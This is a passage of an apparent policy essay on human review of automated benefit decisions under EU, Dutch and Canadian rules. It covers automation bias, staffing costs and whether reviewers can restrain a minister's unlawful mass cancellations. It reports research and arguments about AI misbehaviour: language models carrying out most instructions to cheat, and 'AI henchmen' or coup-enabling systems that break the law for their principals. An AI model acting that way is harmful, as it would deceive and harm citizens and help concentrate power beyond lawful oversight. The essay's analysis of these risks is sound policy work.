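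The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) presents the final guidance as practical help (*Better decision-making with AI*, 2025). Several respondents to the draft asked about its legal status, according to the consultation summary, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). An agency that ignored the guidance wouldn't automatically breach Article 22, but the AP would judge whether the agency's review was meaningful.

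The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns the EDPS's 2025 report into a self-assessment for EU institutions. It is more specific about working conditions than the Dutch guidance. Under the checklist, reviewers should have a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks while they review, and authority to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, the institution should fix the problem before putting the system into service.

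Neither regulator reports trials of its full list of measures in a working agency. Researchers have tested several of the measures separately, mostly outside government.

### Deciding before seeing the proposal

An official who reads the file and records her own view before seeing the software's proposal can't anchor on it. Both regulators suggest this order, though the EDPS does so only for work that isn't urgent.

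In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of presenting an AI's recommendations with 199 people on a nutrition task. Some participants had to answer before they saw the recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations, compared with simply showing the recommendation and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, and an agency can't assume that all its reviewers do.

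In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer over the task. Judging first therefore seems to make people more independent of the AI but no better at recognizing its errors. This helps where the software often makes errors that an official can see, but otherwise it may reduce accuracy.

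For the housing claim, the agency could ask the official to enter the claimant's current monthly income before seeing the software's proposal. That would help if the file included the claimant's statement or a letter from her former employer. If it contained only the tax record, the official would enter the same wrong figure as the software.

### Planted errors and feedback

People are bad at noticing things that rarely happen. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for particular objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer whose software is right 99 times out of 100 has a similar problem, so improving the software may make each remaining error harder to catch.

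Wolfe and colleagues (2007) later found that volunteers missed fewer rare targets after short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback. This supports planting errors in the cases reviewers check, though spotting an object in a picture is simpler than finding a false assumption in a benefit file.

Airport X-ray software inserts images of fictional weapons into real bags at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether she found them. The AP suggests a similar test for automated decisions, called "mystery shopping", in which the organization introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers object. It also suggests mixing randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm flagged, so that reviewers can't assume everyone on the list is suspicious. Dutch tax officials handling childcare benefits didn't have this reason to doubt a flag.

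These checks must not harm anyone. A planted housing claim should be fictional or copied from a closed file, so that no one waits longer for money. Adding randomly chosen people to a fraud review is harder to justify, because it subjects real families to scrutiny when nothing suggests fraud. The agency should at least keep paying them during the review.

Planted errors also let an agency estimate the share of mistakes that reviewers catch. If an agency planted 100 wrong refusals and its officials caught 60, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, give or take about ten percentage points. The estimate would cover only the kinds of error the agency thought to plant. For example, an agency that didn't know tax data lag behind job losses wouldn't plant errors caused by that lag.

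Feedback on real cases is harder to give, because the agency often doesn't know which decisions were right. Successful appeals reveal some wrong refusals, but people don't appeal against benefits they should not have received. Officials who get feedback only from appeals might learn to approve too many claims. The AP recommends tracking how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output, as a starting point, and giving reviewers feedback on their accuracy. It also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm, as it did in Polish job centres.

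The share of planted errors that reviewers catch could help an agency convince a regulator that its review is real, and would be much better evidence than a manual describing what officials are supposed to do. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, records that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) raised serious concerns about its use of automated selection. One concern was that meaningful human intervention didn't always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet show that it did.

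### Second reviewers and training

The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for important decisions. The two reviewers can work in sequence, with one checking the other's decision, or in parallel, without knowing each other's decisions.

Two people don't necessarily resist a machine better than one. Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with individuals in a simulated flight. The crews were just as likely to follow a wrong instruction from the computer when other instruments contradicted it, and to miss a problem the computer hadn't reported. Schikora (2010), which the EDPS cites on two-person decision-making, found more corrupt behaviour with two decision-makers than with one in a laboratory game about corruption. It would be better for two officials to work separately from different evidence, for example with one reading the file and the other telephoning the claimant, but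 neither experiment tested this.

Training has mixed results too. In the flight experiment, training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people obeyed, but not the number of unreported problems they missed. The housing error is the kind this training reduced, because the software proposed a refusal that other evidence contradicted. The EDPS also cites research in which experiencing failures directly during training reduced automation bias. An agency should therefore show its officials real refusals that turned out to be wrong, not just tell them that software can make mistakes.

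A little general knowledge of AI may not help reviewers catch its errors. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simulated aircraft-identification task. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The study doesn't show how agency training would affect these people, but its results are a reason to test staff after a short course.

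The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should target awareness, and argue that focusing on providers neglects the bias's causes in the workplace. The experiments support their doubt about awareness, since the doctors in Pakistan still followed AI's errors after learning to evaluate it critically.

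### How much time, and how many officials?

The AP sets no standard time for a review, because the right amount depends on the decision. It suggests going through the process with reviewers to estimate how long they need. This is sensible for a regulator that covers decisions as different as visas and warehouse work, but an agency still has to choose a review time when it sets its budget.

Suppose the housing agency decides 200,000 cases a year, and a full-time official can spend 1,600 hours a year on reviews. If 20% of the proposals are refusals, the agency would need the following staff:

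| Arrangement | Hours a year | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| Every case for 2 minutes | 6,667 | 4.2 |
| Every case for 20 minutes | 66,667 | 41.7 |
| Only proposed refusals, for 20 minutes | 13,333 | 8.3 |
| Every case for 20 minutes, and refusals twice | 80,000 | 50 |

At two minutes per case, an official can review 240 cases in an eight-hour day. She has time to read the proposal and perhaps glance at the income figure, but not to telephone anyone. At twenty minutes per case, she can review 24. The real number of posts needed would be higher, because officials also need time for training, breaks and meetings. If these left each official only 1,200 hours a year for reviews, the figures in the first two rows would rise to 5.6 and 55.6 posts.

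Whether the extra 37.5 posts are worth paying for depends on what the officials catch. Suppose the software gets 2% of cases wrong, or 4,000 a year, and reviewers catch 20% of these errors when they spend two minutes on each case and 60% when they spend twenty. The longer review would correct another 1,600 cases for 60,000 hours of work. That is 37.5 hours, or about a week of an official's time, for each extra correction. This may be worth the money for a claimant who would otherwise lose her flat, but the agency might prevent more errors by spending some of it on better tax data. These catch rates are invented, but an agency could measure its own by planting cases with known errors before deciding how many people to hire.

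Reviewing only refusals costs a fifth as much as reviewing everything for twenty minutes. It would also have meant that an official looked at the claimant's file before she lost any money. Its main drawback is that nobody would notice benefits paid by mistake, which can later leave people with debts. The agency could check a random sample of approvals to find these mistakes. The EDPS warns that sampling decisions after they take effect may come too late for the people concerned, so sampling suits approvals better than refusals.

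Agencies can also save reviewers' time by giving more of it to the cases that seem to need it. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) found that people anchored less on an AI's answer when they had more time. Giving them more time when the AI had low confidence, and telling them why, improved their decisions in cases where the AI was wrong. The EDPS similarly recommends more scrutiny of low-confidence results. But the housing software could be highly confident about the wrong refusal, because the old tax record clearly put the claimant over the limit. An agency that relied on confidence alone would give her file little time. To catch such errors, it would also need to give extra time to any case in which the claimant's own figures disagree with the record.

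## Does a required reviewer restrain the government or only protect the applicant?

A required reviewer mainly protects the applicant. She can slow an unlawful policy if she can see from each file that the policy is unlawful and her managers can't reassign those files. But none of the three regimes gives her a right to refuse an order, and the law protects officials who report wrongdoing better than those who refuse to take part in it. Article 22's requirement of an authorizing law, and the courts and regulators that can stop a whole system, would probably do more than a reviewer to hinder a government that tried to cancel benefits unlawfully.

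### The argument for restraint

The argument is that carrying out an unlawful policy takes many officials, some of whom will question it, delay it or refuse. Automation lets the government do without these officials. A duty to have a person review each decision keeps them in place, so the government still needs their cooperation.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the first three points about much larger abuses. It argues that anyone seizing a state has so far needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to implement policies, and that AI systems loyal to a few leaders could replace both.

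In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) extend the worry to everyday government. They use the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that serve their principal loyally and break the law whenever doing so helps the principal. They expect government AI agents to have powers that include deciding who is eligible for benefits. They regard a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" as a significant safeguard against tyranny.

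Officials may also hesitate because they fear the consequences for themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an American prison warden who punishes a prisoner by having his medicine withheld. The prisoner can sue the warden. If software ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the software isn't a legal person and the state may be immune. This gap is smaller in the EU, where the GDPR lets people claim compensation from the agency itself.

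### A minister orders mass cancellations

Suppose the housing agency pays benefits to 200,000 people. The statute lets it stop a payment only if it has evidence that the claimant is no longer entitled to it. To save money, a new minister orders the agency to cancel the benefits of all 40,000 claimants who changed address in the past year, because he suspects that many now live with a partner who earns a wage. The agency has no evidence of this for most of them, so the order is unlawful.

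If 100 officials cancel benefits for 40,000 people and spend 20 minutes on each file, the work takes 13,333 hours, or a little over three weeks for each official. All 100 will know what the agency is doing. If the agency has automated its payments, one technician can select the same people from a database and stop their payments in an afternoon, without an advanced AI agent. The argument that automation removes the need for officials therefore already holds for benefits, whether or not it holds for coups.

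### Would officials refuse?

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people refuse instructions that software follows. In one task, an agent reported die rolls for someone else, and higher reports earned more money. In another, the agent declared someone's earnings, which were subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task.

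The result supports the view that people are a source of resistance, but it is hard to apply to a benefits office. The participants were online volunteers playing for small sums, and none risked losing a job. They also received explicit instructions to lie, whereas a clerk would receive an official order from her employer, perhaps with a legal opinion attached. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are old by now, and newer ones may behave differently.

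In practice, agencies have sometimes disregarded warnings from government lawyers. Robodebt ran for four years although government lawyers had warned about its legal basis before it started. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, wrote a memo concluding that the authority had wronged a group of childcare-benefit parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set it aside, and the public didn't learn of it until 2020. In both cases, the lawyers had no power to stop payments or debts.

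A few refusals would barely slow the minister. If 10 of the 100 officials refused and their manager gave their files to the other 90, the work would take about two days longer. If 60 refused, the remaining 40 would need a little over eight weeks, which might be long enough for a claimant to get a court order. But they could finish in less than a week if the manager also cut the review to two minutes per file. A refusal protects a claimant permanently only if the file stays with the official who refused or goes to someone outside the minister's control.

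The minister might also avoid giving an order that anyone could refuse. In the first two studies by Köbis and colleagues, about 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls. About 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine, but only about 15% were when they could set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A minister could tell the agency to tune its fraud model for savings. The reviewers would then receive thousands of plausible proposals to cancel benefits, but no order to cancel them without evidence.

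### Could the software refuse instead?

O'Keefe and colleagues propose an alternative to relying on human reviewers. AI agents with government power would have a duty to obey core parts of the law, and their designers would have to build them to refuse illegal instructions. An agency would have to show that an agent met this standard before using it. They are sceptical of banning AI from government altogether, partly because citizens would lose faster services and partly because officials may need trusted AI systems to monitor untrusted ones.

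Some companies already try to build refusal into their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. One passage, quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters and directs it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This states Anthropic's intention for its own product and doesn't bind a government that buys or builds a different one.

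The evidence that such instructions work is mixed. Köbis and colleagues tested warnings against dishonesty and found that a general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on three of the four models in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls worked best when it came at the end of the user's instructions. In the housing agency, the person writing the user's instructions would work for the minister.

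*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also raises the risk that software could obey the law while defeating its purpose. It might search the 40,000 files for an unsigned page or a late form and find a technical ground for each cancellation. A conscientious official might do the same under pressure, but would find the work tedious. The idea of law-following AI is also at an early stage, and for now software that simply stops payments on a list will do so for anyone with the password. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarize their discussions without claiming a consensus.

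### What a review duty leaves out

Whether a duty of human review would preserve officials' role in restraining the government depends first on where the policy breaks the law. In the minister's case, an official who opens a file will find no evidence of a working partner and should restore the benefit. If officials do this 40,000 times, they will have defeated the policy without ruling on the policy itself.

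Now suppose the minister first issues a regulation that ends the benefit for anyone who has moved in the past year. The regulation may be invalid because it conflicts with the statute, but the reviewer's job is to check whether the claimant falls under it. She finds that the claimant moved in March and confirms the cancellation. Reviewing each case doesn't help, because any illegality is in the regulation itself, and the claimant needs a court to rule on that.

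The reviewer's power to overrule the software also doesn't let her overrule her employer. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that she be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, which doesn't include a minister's order. If her manager told her to confirm every cancellation, the agency would arguably breach Article 26, which requires it to give her real authority, but that breach wouldn't by itself entitle her to disobey.

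German civil-service law gives officials only a narrow right to refuse orders. Under section 36 of the Civil Servants' Status Act, which covers state and local civil servants, an official who doubts that an order is lawful must tell her superior and, if he insists, the next superior up. If that person confirms the order, she must carry it out and is no longer personally responsible. She can refuse only if the conduct would violate human dignity, or if it is punishable and she can recognize this. The release from responsibility largely removes the fear of personal liability, on which part of the restraint argument depends. But she can demand the confirmation in writing, so a later court or inquiry can identify who confirmed the order. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, civil servants in the United States have a right to refuse unlawful orders, but its extent is unclear.

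Managers can more easily move a reluctant reviewer to other work than argue with her, and none of the three regimes forbids this. The AI Act would require her replacement to be competent and trained, but not independent. Managers could also let one official approve a thousand cancellations with a single click.

Article 22 is the strongest of the three against bulk approval. An official who approves a thousand cases at once has no real influence on any of them, so the decisions are solely automated and need an authorizing law. The 2023 text of Canada's directive is weaker because it requires only that a person make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A department could argue that bulk approval meets this requirement. The 2024 proposal to require review "for accuracy and appropriateness" would make that argument much harder.

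### What protects a reviewer who objects?

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive bans retaliation against people who report through the proper channels. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it covers employees, part-time workers, contractors and suppliers, but some member states may be late in applying it to AI. A clerk in the housing agency would qualify, and so would a consultant who maintained its software.

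The protection has covered reports about the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the Act on the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But the oversight duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. If the clerk reported today that nobody was properly overseeing the cancellations, her agency would not yet be in breach of those duties.

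A clerk with a complaint about a welfare agency also has to find the right place to report it, which would normally be the agency's internal channel or a national authority. The AI Office runs a confidential reporting tool, but Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* describes it as a tool for insiders at AI developers.

More basically, the directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law in the fields it lists. Data protection is one of them, so the clerk could safely report that the agency was making solely automated decisions without an authorizing law. If she reported that the minister had broken a national benefits statute, she would be protected only if her own country's law covered such reports. In either case, the protection covers only reporting. If she also refused to process the cancellations, her employer could try to discipline her for the refusal and argue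 that it was unrelated to her report.

EU law protects data protection officers more strongly than human reviewers. Public authorities other than courts must appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the GDPR and monitors compliance. Under Article 38, nobody may instruct this officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalize the officer for doing it. The people who carry out human intervention under Article 22 have no such guarantee, and neither do the overseers required by the AI Act. The EDPS's checklist includes protection from reprisal, but it is only guidance and applies only to EU institutions.

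Canada's equivalent is the Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act, in force since 2007. It bans reprisals against public servants who report wrongdoing, which includes breaking an Act of Parliament, gross mismanagement and a serious breach of a code of conduct. Cancelling benefits in violation of the benefits statute would count as wrongdoing. Skipping the human decision that the directive requires would be harder to classify that way, because the directive isn't an Act or a regulation. The official could report it as gross mismanagement but would have to prove more than a broken rule.

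The Integrity Commissioner, who investigates these disclosures, may also decline a matter that results from a balanced and informed decision on public policy. This is a sensible way to keep political disagreements out of the process, but it also lets a department present the mass cancellations as a policy choice that the official simply disliked.

Job security helps her more directly. Under the Financial Administration Act, a department needs cause to dismiss or demote most federal public servants for disciplinary reasons, and an employee can challenge the penalty. However, Canadian labour adjudicators generally expect employees to obey an order first and complain afterwards, unless it is illegal or dangerous. An official who refused would risk losing her salary if the adjudicator disagreed with her about the law.

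Deputy heads, who could block a whole Level III system under Canada's scheme, have much less protection from removal than the clerks who handle individual files. Deputy ministers serve at the government's pleasure, so the prime minister can replace one without proving misconduct.

### Where each regime would put someone able to stop it

The table shows how each regime applies to the minister's order. The Canadian rows use the 2023 text, and the AI Act row assumes that the Act's high-risk duties already apply.

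| | Who acts in each case? | Who could stop all the cancellations? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Levels I and II | Nobody has to | Nobody the directive names | The software may cancel benefits alone |
| Canada, Levels III and IV | An official makes the final decision | The deputy head (III) or the Treasury Board (IV), before launch | Those approving the system belong to the government or depend on it |
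| GDPR Article 22 | An official with real influence, unless a law authorizes automation | The data protection authority or a court | The article no longer applies if officials properly review each case |
| AI Act | A trained overseer can intervene but needn't see every case | Whoever the agency lets halt the system, or the market surveillance authority | A plain database search probably isn't an AI system |

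Canada requires approval at launch, which is too early to cover this order. The housing system may have launched years earlier, under another minister, with approval to process claims normally. Using it to cancel 40,000 benefits might count as a change of function, which would require the department to update its Algorithmic Impact Assessment. But the department itself would decide whether the change was big enough to require an update, while its minister waited for results.

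The AI Act's halt function could be very effective if the supervisor who held it were willing to use it. But the minister can find people who have moved without a fraud model. If the technician uses a simple search on address changes, the Act probably doesn't apply, because people wrote every rule in it. Canada's directive would probably still apply, because the search replaces an official's judgement about evidence and the minister's criterion doesn't come from legislation.

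Article 22, by contrast, restrains the minister before any reviewer becomes involved. If he bypasses the officials without an authorizing law, the data protection authority can ban the processing before any claimant complains. He couldn't override the statute's evidence requirement by issuing his own regulation. If he keeps the officials to avoid Article 22, he has to give them real influence, and then some of the 40,000 files will reach people who notice that the evidence is missing. Either way, carrying out the order becomes slower and more visible, but it remains possible, especially for a government with the majority to pass the law it needs.

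### The case against relying on officials

Giving officials more power to resist a cruel policy also lets them block a fair one. Boston's housing staff, for example, used their discretion to defeat a rule meant to integrate public housing. The argument that reviewers restrain the government tends to depend on officials being more decent than the minister, but they are sometimes worse, and claimants can't vote them out.

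Elected governments are also entitled to have their lawful policies carried out. Suppose the minister had won an election by promising to lower the income limit for housing benefit, and parliament had passed the change. If officials who thought this harsh quietly delayed the cancellations, they would be overruling voters, and the delay would depend on which clerk had the file. This objection is decisive against a general right to refuse policies one dislikes. It has little force against a right to refuse orders that the statute forbids, although officials and ministers will often disagree about whether the statute forbids a particular order.

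A weak reviewer may even make an abuse easier by taking the blame for it, as a "moral crumple zone." Elish developed this idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) from several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, and argues that blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology.

A required reviewer could also protect the minister. If each of the 40,000 letters carried a clerk's name, he could tell parliament that a trained official had approved every cancellation, even though the clerk had two minutes per file and a manager counting her refusals. In one respect this is worse than having no reviewer, because full automation would leave the minister with nobody else to blame. Good records reduce the danger. If they showed that each clerk approved 240 cancellations a day and had been instructed to do so, attention would turn to the people who set the pace.

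These objections support a narrower power than refusal. A reviewer who finds the same legal fault in many files could have the right to suspend those cases and refer the question to a court or an independent regulator. The agency would keep paying the benefits until it had an answer, and her manager couldn't reassign the files in the meantime. She wouldn't decide whether the policy was lawful, so a biased or stubborn official would have less room to impose her own views. If the average benefit is €400 a month, pausing all 40,000 cancellations for two months would still cost €32 million, some of it paid to people who were not entitled to it. None of the three regimes gives reviewers this power.
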